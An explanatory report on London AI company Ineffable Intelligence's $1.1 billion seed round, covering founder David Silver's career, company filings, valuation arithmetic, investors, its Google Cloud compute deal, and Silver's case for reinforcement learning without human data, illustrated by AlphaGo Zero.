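# Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion seed round

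## David Silver, his company and how a seed round works

On 27 April 2026 Ineffable Intelligence, a five-month-old artificial intelligence company in London, announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in a seed round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Ineffable had no product. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, describes the deal as Europe's largest seed financing to date.

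Seed rounds usually raise a few million dollars, so the size of this one would have made news by itself. The company's plan was also unusual. Muvija M reported for Reuters that Ineffable aims to build a "superlearner", a system that would acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without the human-produced data that the best-known AI products of 2026 depend on. Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the round, and the British government took a stake. The company had nothing to sell yet, so it had mainly the record of its founder, David Silver, to offer investors.

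### Silver's career

Silver, born in 1976, began studying computer science at Christ's College, Cambridge, in 1994. He became friends there with Demis Hassabis, who later cofounded DeepMind. After graduating, Silver cofounded the video games company Elixir Studios, where he was chief technology officer and lead programmer.

Silver took a year out from the games industry and read in search of a direction. He came across *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and "something just connected", he recalled in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in the computing society magazine Communications of the ACM. He already played Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, at a club in a Hampstead church crypt. Computers were still bad at the game. In 2004 he began a doctorate under Sutton at the University of Alberta,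 hoping that a program could learn Go through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Sutton and Barto later received ACM's 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for laying the foundations of the method.

By the time Silver finished in 2009, he and Sylvain Gelly, a researcher in Paris, had built MoGo, one of the strongest Go programs at the time. It succeeded on a small board of nine lines by nine, but no program could yet beat a professional on the full board of nineteen by nineteen.

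Silver got the means to try again at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Hassabis and others started in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. He advised the company from its first year, joined full time in 2013 and came to lead its reinforcement learning team. He also taught at University College London, where he is still a professor. In 2016 AlphaGo, the program he built at DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living Go players. Its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games, and MuZero then did so without being given the rules. In 2019 AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a fast and complicated video game. More recently, AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

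Accounts differ slightly on how much of this work was Silver's own. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia partners Huang and Lin, calls him "the lead researcher and technical force behind the Alpha series", but Sequoia had just invested in his company. A safer guide is *Professor David Silver FRS*, a profile from the Royal Society, the British scientific academy that elected him in 2021. It credits him with leading AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which are two of the best-known results in the history of AI, and with co-leading AlphaStar and an earlier project on learning to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

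Silver left DeepMind in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned. According to a source Kahn described as familiar with Silver's thinking, Silver had told friends he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI". The problem he had in mind was superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

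### Language models and reinforcement learning

Most of the AI that the public uses, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is built on large language models, or LLMs. An LLM is first trained to predict text, in a broad stage called pre-training. Developers run an enormous quantity of human writing through the model, which predicts each next word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word a little more likely next time. Grammar, facts and habits of reasoning all help with these predictions, so the model picks up a good deal of each. In a second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model for use. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down, and further training makes the kinds of answers they liked more frequent.

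In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, usually in a game or a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Somebody has to decide beforehand what earns the reward. This is easy in Go, where a win can count as one point and a loss as none. A program that knows nothing starts by placing stones more or less at random. It gradually becomes more likely to play moves that appeared in games it won and less likely to play moves from games it lost, and over a very large number of games it develops something like skill. Kahn compares the process to operant conditioning, psychologists' term for shaping behaviour through its consequences. Because the program learns without examples to copy, it can settle on moves that a teacher would have advised against.

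The two methods overlap. Post-training is already partly reinforcement learning, with human approval as the reward, and laboratories also reward their language models for results a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. Silver is a co-author of the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of language models. Ineffable differs in choosing to do without pre-training. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns only from the consequences of its own actions, in a world built to teach it.

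### How the company came into being

On paper, George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor, set up the company in November 2025, not Silver. Kahn (2026) reported this in Fortune, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, after going through the filings at Companies House, the UK business register. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial summary of company data, gives the date as 19 November and the company number as 16865241. The registered address is a third-floor office in Altrincham, Cheshire, which well over a thousand other companies also use. Such addresses are common for young firms and don't indicate where their staff work.

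Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. A month later Rose ceased to be a "person with significant control", which in British law means someone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, or controls it by some other means. Rose may still have kept a smaller holding. By late spring, CorpSignals listed a single controlling owner, resident in the UK, with at least 75 per cent, and two directors, one resident in the UK and one in Canada. CorpSignals gives no names, but the countries and dates fit Silver and Rose. If so, control had passed to Silver well before the April announcement. The company issued new shares on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May, the last after the announcement. Rose resigned as a director in July.

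A spokesperson for Ineffable told Kahn that Rose was a friend of Silver's who helped get the company running and then became an adviser, and that Silver does not regard him as a cofounder. This is consistent with Rose's own web page and LinkedIn profile, which give his title as "founding advisor". The dates suggest an innocent reason for the arrangement, since Silver was still a DeepMind employee in November and a friend with no such tie could register a company more easily. That is an inference, and the filings don't show how much Rose contributed in those first weeks.

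Ineffable uses the word "cofounder" loosely. In September 2026 it gave the title to six people who had joined Silver, four of them from DeepMind. In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, published in The Next Web, Constantin (2026) pointed out that none of the six had founded the company. The man who registered it does not have the title. The title evidently marks seniority and perhaps a share in the ownership, so the company register is a better guide to who was present at the start.

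Flying Fish Partners, a small Seattle venture firm, made the first outside investment in Ineffable about four months before the April announcement, according to GeekWire. That was around the turn of the year, when Silver was about to take over. Huang and Lin nonetheless call the April deal Ineffable's "first round". Both can be true, because a new company often takes a little money from an early backer before it holds a full round.

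### Seed rounds and valuations

A company without revenue can rarely borrow, so it raises money by selling shares, usually in a series of rounds. A guide from the British Business Bank, the UK government's economic development bank, lists "pre-seed" money first. It comes from the founder's savings, friends, family or wealthy individuals, generally before there is even a rough first version of a product. *Show me the money* (2026), a guide from the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that friends and family tend to buy ordinary shares at a set price, which gives the company its first, informal valuation. Professional investors want more than ordinary shares at a set price, and they commonly first invest in the seed round.

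In a hypothetical company, the founder owns all 8 million shares. An investor agrees that the business is worth $8 million, or $1 a share, and puts in $2 million in return for 2 million new shares. The $8 million is the pre-money valuation. Adding the $2 million investment gives the post-money valuation of $10 million. The investor now owns 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20 per cent of the company.

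The founder's stake has fallen from 100 per cent to 80 per cent, which is usually called dilution. Scottish Enterprise's *Raising equity funding* illustrates it with a company that has only one share. If the company issues a second share to an investor, the founder's stake falls to half. Dilution need not make the founder poorer. In the 80 per cent example, the founder's shares were worth $8 million both before and after the deal, because the new money went into the company and the founder sold no shares.

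The $10 million figure applies the price of the newest shares to all the others, so nobody has actually paid that amount. The company has few or no profits or assets, and the price is only what one buyer and one seller could agree on. Professional investors also usually insist on preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is later sold for a low price. A headline valuation prices every share the same. Newspapers often leave out "pre-money" and "post-money", so two reports of the same deal can differ by the whole amount raised.

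When several investors join a round, one normally leads it. The lead investor examines the company, negotiates the price and terms, and commits a large part of the money. The others accept the terms the lead has agreed. Sequoia and Lightspeed co-led Ineffable's round, so the $5.1 billion valuation is mostly those two firms' judgement.

Ordinary seed rounds are small. Most young companies fail, and investors who know little about a business will risk little money on it. Founders don't want to sell many shares while the price is at its lowest, and a company with a handful of employees couldn't spend a fortune sensibly. So the two sides agree on enough money to test the idea for a year or two. If the test goes well, the company sells more shares at a higher price.

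Early funding rounds in Britain are usually much smaller. Companies with no product or revenue raise £50,000 to £250,000 in their first pre-seed round and give up 10 to 20 per cent of their shares, according to figures from the legal services firm SeedLegals in Growth Business' *What is pre-seed funding?*. Another Growth Business guide, undated and probably some years old, puts seed rounds at £250,000 to £750,000 for companies worth about £1 million before the investment. The state's new £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in AI companies, expects a typical investment to be £1–10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. An investment of £10 million would be little more than one per cent of Ineffable's round.

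Ineffable raised 550 times as much as the invented company. Subtracting that $1.1 billion from the $5.1 billion valuation leaves a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. If all the money went on new shares at that price, the investors received about 21.6 per cent of the company, which is an ordinary share for a seed round and close to the 20 per cent in the example.

The size of the stake sold also helps to explain the valuation. If the $8 million company had tried to raise $1.1 billion at its own valuation, the new investors would have ended up with more than 99 per cent of it, leaving the founder little to work for. A founder who needs $1.1 billion and will give up only about a fifth of the company needs investors who will value it at more than $5 billion, whatever it has or has not built. Part of Ineffable's valuation may therefore reflect the size of its budget as much as anyone's estimate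 of its prospects. The budget does not explain why investors were willing to commit so much at once, before the cheap early test that a seed round normally pays for.

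## How the round grew, who invested and what the money has bought

Venture capitalists were interested in Silver well before he had a company. Heather Gorham, then a partner at Flying Fish, contacted him in early 2024 to hear about new approaches to reinforcement learning. Kahn, drawing on GeekWire's account, says Gorham also wanted her firm to invest at the start if he ever left DeepMind, and it did. At the end of January 2026, Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported his departure and the new company's search for venture capital.

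The Financial Times reported on the deal on 17 February. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, says Silver was raising about $1 billion in a round led by Sequoia, at a valuation of roughly $4 billion before the new money came in. His departure had started a fierce competition among investors. Alfred Lin, Sequoia's managing partner, and Sonya Huang, another partner, flew to London to meet him. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were in talks to invest. Negotiations were continuing, and the terms could change.

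The newspaper did not name its sources for any of this. Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for ‘superhuman intelligence’ startup*, an article for the start-up news site Sifted, attributes the terms to "people with knowledge of the deal". They evidently knew the terms, because the announcement ten weeks later matched their account on the price, Sequoia's leading role and two of the three technology companies. The reported fierce competition is harder to check. Talk of eager rivals helps whoever is selling the shares, and sources close to an unfinished deal often have a stake in its outcome. The trip to London is easier to believe, since Lin and Huang later wrote Sequoia's announcement of the investment.

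### The same price with more money

February reports valued Ineffable at $4 billion, and by April the figure was $5.1 billion. The February figure is a pre-money valuation and the April figure is post-money, as Cooley specifies in its notice. The difference therefore does not mean that Ineffable, which had no product or published result, gained more than a quarter in value in ten weeks. The table shows both sets of terms on the same basis.

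| | Reported on 17 February | Announced on 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| New money | about $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | about $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Post-money valuation | about $5.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Share of the company sold | about 20% | about 21.6% |
| Lead investors | Sequoia | Sequoia and Lightspeed |

The pre-money valuation hardly changed. The $1.1 billion difference between the two headline valuations is the cash investors put in, and the only real growth is the extra $100 million the company decided to take.

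If the existing shareholders held 400 million shares worth $10 each, the company would issue 100 million new ones to raise $1 billion and 110 million to raise $1.1 billion. Investors would pay $10 a share either way. With the larger round, Silver and the other existing shareholders would keep 78.4 per cent of the company instead of 80 per cent, and the company would have another $100 million to spend.

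All these figures are rounded. The April figures are consistent with a pre-money valuation from $3.9 billion to $4.1 billion, and the February figures are even less precise. That valuation may therefore have risen or fallen slightly between February and April, but it cannot have risen by a quarter.

Press reports made the mistake easy. Dharampal-Hornby wrote that the round "values the new company at around $4bn", without mentioning that this left out the new money. In June, The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* described the single round as if it were two deals, a $1.1 billion seed round and later backing from Sequoia and Nvidia at $5.1 billion.

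When investors want more shares than a company has offered, it can raise the price or sell more shares at the same price. Ineffable seems to have sold more shares, though not many more. If rival bids pushed the valuation up, they did so before 17 February. That Lightspeed appeared as a second lead fits this reading, although it may have been involved all along and the newspaper's sources just didn't mention it.

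### The investors

Huang and Lin of Sequoia wrote that their firm was co-leading the round, and Lightspeed said that it was too. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Lightspeed, also confirms Lightspeed's role and adds that Lightspeed manages more than $40 billion.

Nvidia and Google both invested, Muvija M reported on the day of the announcement. The law firm Ashurst has confirmed that it advised Google. Ineffable's founder had just left Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, apparently on good terms. Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, publicly wished his old university friend well with "his exciting new venture", according to The Decoder.

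Quartz's list of investors, which came from the company, includes Index Ventures, a large European and American venture firm, and DST Global, an investment firm known for big stakes in internet companies. Index Ventures' article *The Superlearner* calls the investment "the ultimate people bet", one that rests on Silver's ability to steer towards something nobody can yet fully describe. That is an unusually frank description of the risk for an investor's announcement.

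On 30 April Goodwin disclosed that it had also advised three smaller investors in the round, Flying Fish, Evantic and BOND. Evantic is a venture firm that Matt Miller founded in 2025, so it was barely older than Ineffable. BOND invests in technology companies from early growth to maturity. EQT Ventures, part of the Swedish investment group EQT, also invested. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, an article by four of its staff, including Sriramagiri and Persson, explains their reasoning. The British state invested through the Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank, which put in $20 million.

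That makes twelve known investors, and there were probably more. Ashurst's list ends with "among others", and Goodwin mentions other clients in the round without naming them.

Microsoft is on none of these lists. In February it was only in talks, so it may have decided against investing or failed to agree terms. It could in theory be an unnamed investor, but companies raising money usually want to publicize a backer of that size.

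Nvidia's contribution is the largest reported for any single investor, but the figure rests on a single report and is best treated as unconfirmed. Quartz reported that Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million, and credited the figure to The Next Web. Quartz does not say how The Next Web knew, and The Next Web's June article names Nvidia as a backer without repeating the amount. The sum is plausible, since it would be about 23 per cent of the round and 4.9 per cent of the company, leaving plenty of room for two lead investors. The British Business Bank is the only investor in the round to have publicly disclosed the size of its contribution.

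The company register may give a better answer. A private British company has to file a confirmation statement at least once a year, and the first one lists the shareholders and how many shares each holds. Ineffable's first is due at the start of December 2026. Multiplying the number of shares Nvidia holds by the price per share in the round would give a fair estimate of what it paid, if it holds them in its own name.

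The register offers a rough check on the announced terms. CorpSignals gives neither the number nor the price of the shares issued in the spring, so those issues can't confirm that $1.1 billion arrived. The ownership entry is more useful. It lists a single owner with at least 75 per cent, which is just compatible with the new investors holding 21.6 per cent and everyone else 78.4 per cent. If that owner is Silver, at most 3.4 per cent is left for Rose, the early employees and Flying Fish's first investment. However, the entry dates from the beginning of the year and may not include the new shares. It could also refer to votes, which need not match shares.

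### Chips from two of the shareholders

Ineffable's main purchase so far is computing power, and the suppliers are Nvidia and Google. In May the company announced that it was working with Nvidia on the engineering of a large cluster of graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that do most of the world's AI training. On 16 June, at Google Cloud's summit in London, it named Google's cloud business as its "exclusive infrastructure partner", as Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* reported. (Kahn dates the agreement to July, but both articles from the time of the summit put it in June.)

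Under the agreement, Ineffable rents machines that Google calls A5X. Each is built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 of Nvidia's newest GPUs wired together to work almost as one computer. Computer Weekly describes the planned installation as one of the world's largest clusters of these chips. The Next Web makes the narrower claim that it will be one of the largest clusters of A5X machines, which only Google offers. These rankings meant little in June, because the chips were not yet on general sale and nobody had many of them. Neither article gives the number of chips or the price.

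Silver told Computer Weekly, "We aren't just looking for processors". When a system learns from experience, a fast network between the machines matters almost as much as the chips. In pre-training a language model, the text already exists, and the chips process it in an order engineers can plan in advance. A system that learns from experience has to produce its own data as it goes. Some machines run the simulated world, others run the current version of the agent and choose its actions, and others use the results to improve the agent. The improved version then has to get back to the machines that choose the actions. If that takes too long, the machines gather experience with an outdated agent and expensive chips stand idle.

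Lasse Espeholt, who joined from DeepMind to run the company's computing, has worked on this problem for years. He was a lead author of IMPALA and SEED RL, two well-known systems for large-scale reinforcement learning. IMPALA gathered experience on many machines and corrected mathematically for some of them using a slightly old copy of the agent. SEED RL moved the choice of actions onto central, specialised chips, so the other machines only had to run the simulation. Sequoia Capital (2026) traces Ineffable's present set-up to both systems in the notes to a podcast episode of 13 October.

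The exclusive agreement with Google makes Ineffable dependent on one supplier, which is also a shareholder and, through DeepMind, a competitor in the search for superintelligence. Part of Google's investment will return to it as rent, and Nvidia earns money when Google buys its chips. Sceptics of the AI boom regard this circular flow as a way of inflating prices. On the other hand, Silver spent more than a decade at a Google laboratory, and several of his staff know Google's systems. He says the company looked at the whole market before choosing. With the newest chips in short supply, a supplier that owns shares in the company also has some reason to serve it early. Ineffable became the first customer for A5X, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026), a page on a forecasting site.

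### Twenty people

Espeholt is one of six people who received the title of cofounder in September. The other three from DeepMind, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, all worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Constantin saw the hires as an attempt to rebuild a particular team from before DeepMind reorganised around Gemini.

Their jobs, which Kahn lists, suggest how Ineffable plans to work. Oh runs reinforcement learning. In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so that a computer search does part of the design. Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. Czarnecki, who leads the science team, specialises in settings where many agents cooperate or compete. At DeepMind he worked on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. This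 experience matters to a company working without human data because other agents can serve as opponents that improve at the same rate as the learner, as AlphaZero's copies of itself did.

Apps managed large research projects at DeepMind and now leads what the company calls "mission acceleration". Alexandre Laterre, formerly head of research at the London AI company InstaDeep, runs research engineering. Gorham, the sixth, moved from Flying Fish to work on computing, fundraising and operations, and helped arrange the Google Cloud agreement. Ineffable confirmed the appointments to Kahn but would not discuss them.

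The company had 20 people in October, according to Sequoia's podcast notes, or $55 million of seed money per person. Even if every employee cost $2 million a year, the annual payroll would be $40 million, less than 4 per cent of the round. The episode has a chapter on computing power per person, and that ratio is probably the best guide to the budget, since the investors have paid for a few people to run an experiment on a great many chips.

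Ineffable has not said publicly how much of the money it has spent. A new private company in Britain has up to 21 months after incorporation to file its first accounts, so there may be no official figures before August 2027. Heavy spending probably began only recently, because Google did not make the A5X machines generally available until November 2026. As the first customer, Ineffable may well have had some earlier, but it is very unlikely to have run its largest experiments over the summer.

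### The company in December 2026

A little over a year after its incorporation, Ineffable has no product and has published no research. On 14 November, FutureSearch found no papers, and nothing technical on the company's website beyond an introductory note from January. In late September the company was still advertising for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", which suggests it was still building the worlds in which its system is supposed to learn. It has not announced another funding round, and the share issue of 8 May was most likely part of the April round.

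Ineffable's silence so far is weak evidence either way. Laboratories often take more than a year to produce anything worth publishing, and Ineffable had to wait for its chips. Young companies often show early results to impress new investors, but Ineffable has enough money that it won't need to do so soon. FutureSearch notes that Silver's teams at DeepMind tended to hold back small findings until they had a major one.

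On the October podcast, however, Silver gave a timeline that outsiders can check. He predicted strong evidence for his approach within a year and superintelligence within three. He was talking to Huang, whose firm co-led the round, not to a hostile interviewer, and founders tend to be optimistic about their own schedules. He also said that the company intends to "publicly share" the science it develops in simulation.

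FutureSearch used these remarks to forecast when the company will release its first public technical result of any kind, including a short paper, a benchmark score or a demonstration. The median date is 15 November 2027, a month after Silver's deadline for strong evidence. The forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of a result by mid-February 2027, a 25 per cent chance by late May and a 10 per cent chance of none before 2030. It relies heavily on Silver's interview, so it is a weak independent check on his claims. The wide range of dates is still reasonable, because a scientist who expects good results within a year may choose not to publish them. Safe Superintelligence, another well-funded laboratory with a famous founder, has published nothing in more than two years.

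## Silver's case for AI that learns without human data

Ineffable has published no research, so the best evidence about its plan comes from Silver's interviews, an essay he wrote with Sutton in 2025 and the systems he built at DeepMind. Silver's main argument is that language models learn from a limited supply of human writing, while a system that learns from the results of its own actions can get more data by acting again. In his view, that data can go beyond what people already know.

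In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared human data to "a kind of fossil fuel that has provided an amazing shortcut". He likened a system that learns for itself to renewable energy and said it could go on learning "forever, without limit". The comparison is partly about quantity, since the supply of good human text is finite. Human text also limits what a model can learn, because pre-training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. In NVIDIA's announcement of its joint work with Ineffable, Silver said researchers have largely solved "the easier problem of AI", building systems that know what humans already know. He thinks discovering new knowledge is the harder problem and needs a different method.

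Silver illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which a large language model is released into a world that believes the earth is flat. The model cannot interact with the real world to test that belief. Silver told WIRED that it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. The remark about code is aimed at other AI laboratories, many of which hope that language models will reach superintelligence by doing AI research themselves.

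The flat-earth thought experiment is mostly fair to a model that can only read. Writers who believe in a flat earth might still record that ships disappear hull first and that travellers see new stars as they go south. A very good reader could work out from those reports that the earth is round, but somebody would still have to go and look to settle the question. However, the thought experiment does not show that reading is harmful. A system that had read the whole flat-earth library and could also take measurements would find out the truth too, perhaps sooner than one that had read nothing, because it would have learned from the library where the ships go. Silver has given a good reason to add experience, but he needs a further reason to leave out human data. His best evidence for that comes from Go.

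### The "Era of Experience" essay

Silver and Sutton make the argument most fully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They contend that the human data good enough to improve a strong model has run out or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurements for either claim. Most of the essay is a technical programme for agents that would differ from chatbots in how long they learn, what they do, what earns them reward and how they reason.

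A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want an agent to live in one long stream of experience, as an animal does, and to keep adapting for months or years. An agent with a distant goal could then take steps that bring no benefit, or even do some harm, in the short term. Their example is a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and activity over many months and changes its advice as the trends become clear.

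The agent would also act on the world directly. Chatbots mainly exchange text with users, a channel people designed for their own convenience. The essay's agents would run code, operate computers and, in some cases, point telescopes or move a laboratory robot arm, then observe the results. Silver and Sutton call such actions and observations "grounded", meaning they connect the agent to its environment without a person in between.

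Rewards should be grounded as well. In the usual way of adjusting a chatbot, a person judges an answer before anybody has acted on it. If the answer is a cake recipe, an expert decides whether it looks good. A grounded reward would come from somebody who had baked the cake and eaten it. An expert will mark down a strange recipe that happens to be excellent, so an agent that depends on the expert's approval can't discover it. The essay lists dozens of possible grounded signals, including exam results, energy consumption and profit, and sketches a way for users to adjust which of them count.

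The last part of the programme concerns reasoning. Language models that "think" before answering do so largely in human language, and Silver and Sutton doubt that this is the most efficient way to think. They also worry that a system trained on human thought will inherit its mistaken assumptions. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing ideas against the world. An agent could do the same by building a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the results of its actions, and correcting it when its predictions fail.

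The essay is less strict about human data than the company is. Silver and Sutton allow language models to help with planning, and suggest that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". They note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but much of that experience is of people. Ineffable's investors, by contrast, describe an approach with no pre-training at all. A reader can therefore accept nearly everything in the essay and still think the company has made its task needlessly hard.

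### The terms of reinforcement learning

The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. In Go, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, acts and receives a reward, which is often zero. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

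To compare rewards that arrive at different times, researchers use the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps after r₁ adds about 0.37 to the return, and one 1,000 steps after r₁ adds about 0.00004. The value of a state is the average return the agent would get if it started there and followed its policy.

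In Go the only reward is the result, scored here as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it need not be discounted. The value of a position is therefore a forecast of the result. A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.2 means a 60 per cent chance of winning.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example of what Silver has in mind. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program that began with random play and saw no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) said that the program "becomes its own teacher". It does this by repeating four steps.

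A neural network first takes in the position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, with an entry for every possible move, and a value, v, that forecasts the result. The network's internal numbers, or parameters, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program then improves on the network's suggestions by looking ahead, with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its running average for every move along the line. To decide which move to follow at each point, the program adds two numbers and takes the move with the highest total. One is Q, the average evaluation of the positions to which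 the move has led so far. The other is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected:

U = k × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so the search tries a move with a high P early but keeps returning to it only if the positions it leads to turn out to be good.

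Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 1,600 simulations, the search has visited A 200 times, B 1,300 times and C 100 times. Dividing by 1,600 gives new probabilities of 0.125, 0.8125 and 0.0625. The network had given A twice B's probability, but the search now favors B. If k is 1 and the averages stay steady, visits would split in roughly this way when B's average evaluation is only about 0.11 higher than A's, which is between five and six percentage points in the chance of winning.

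| Move | Network's probability | Search visits | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,300 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0625 |

Next the program plays the game out against itself. For the first 30 moves it picks each move at random in proportion to its visits, so it would play B about 81 per cent of the time, and after that it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates as unlikely. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every position with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

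Finally, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the search's probabilities, π, and to the actual result. It does this by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The middle term multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adds up the results. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term uses a small constant, c, to discourage extreme values of the parameters, θ, and so keep the network from memorising games. In the example, if the network had forecast 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.64. The middle term would be about 1.19, and training could reduce it to about 0.60 by making p equal to π.

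The improved network then guides the next searches, making them stronger and their targets better. In the published version, each new network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current best one before it could replace it in generating games. Without the result z, the network and the search could reinforce each other's mistakes. Including z guards against this because the rules of Go determine who won, whatever the program predicted.

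### What the Go results show

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the resulting program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

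| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also discovered much of what people know about Go without being taught. Three hours into the first run, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 70 hours it was playing subtle, balanced games. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use and later replaced some with new ones. It sometimes learned things in an odd order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

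AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee partly because it had a better network. Silver's investors Huang and Lin overstate the effect of removing human data when they write that dropping human pre-training and relying on self-play raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Silver and colleagues tested how much the network's design mattered by training four networks on the same set of games. A more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. These gains come from a different test and can't simply be subtracted from the overall increase, but they are large enough to account for most of it.

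AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some features that programmers had designed by hand. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11 and was rated 327 Elo points higher, though some of that gap may be due to the hand-designed features rather than the human games. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Human data may have left it with some weaknesses, but did not keep it near the human level once it trained by reinforcement learning.

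Imitation without reinforcement learning did much worse. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design only to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence that pure imitation has a ceiling, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a system that begins by imitating people can never surpass them.

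### How much human data the other systems used

The original AlphaGo learned first from about 30 million positions in online games between strong amateurs, then from playing itself. AlphaGo Zero dispensed with the human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still needed the exact rules of each game. Although the algorithm was general, each player it produced specialized in one game, a limit that matters for a company hoping to build one system that learns everything. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

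MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, searched without using the rules of the game. It learned its own model of the game, which predicted only the reward, the value and the likely good moves it needed for planning. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It is the closest of Silver's game-playing systems to the world model in the essay. But it still needed the real game, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and determined the winner. MuZero could play that game millions of times.

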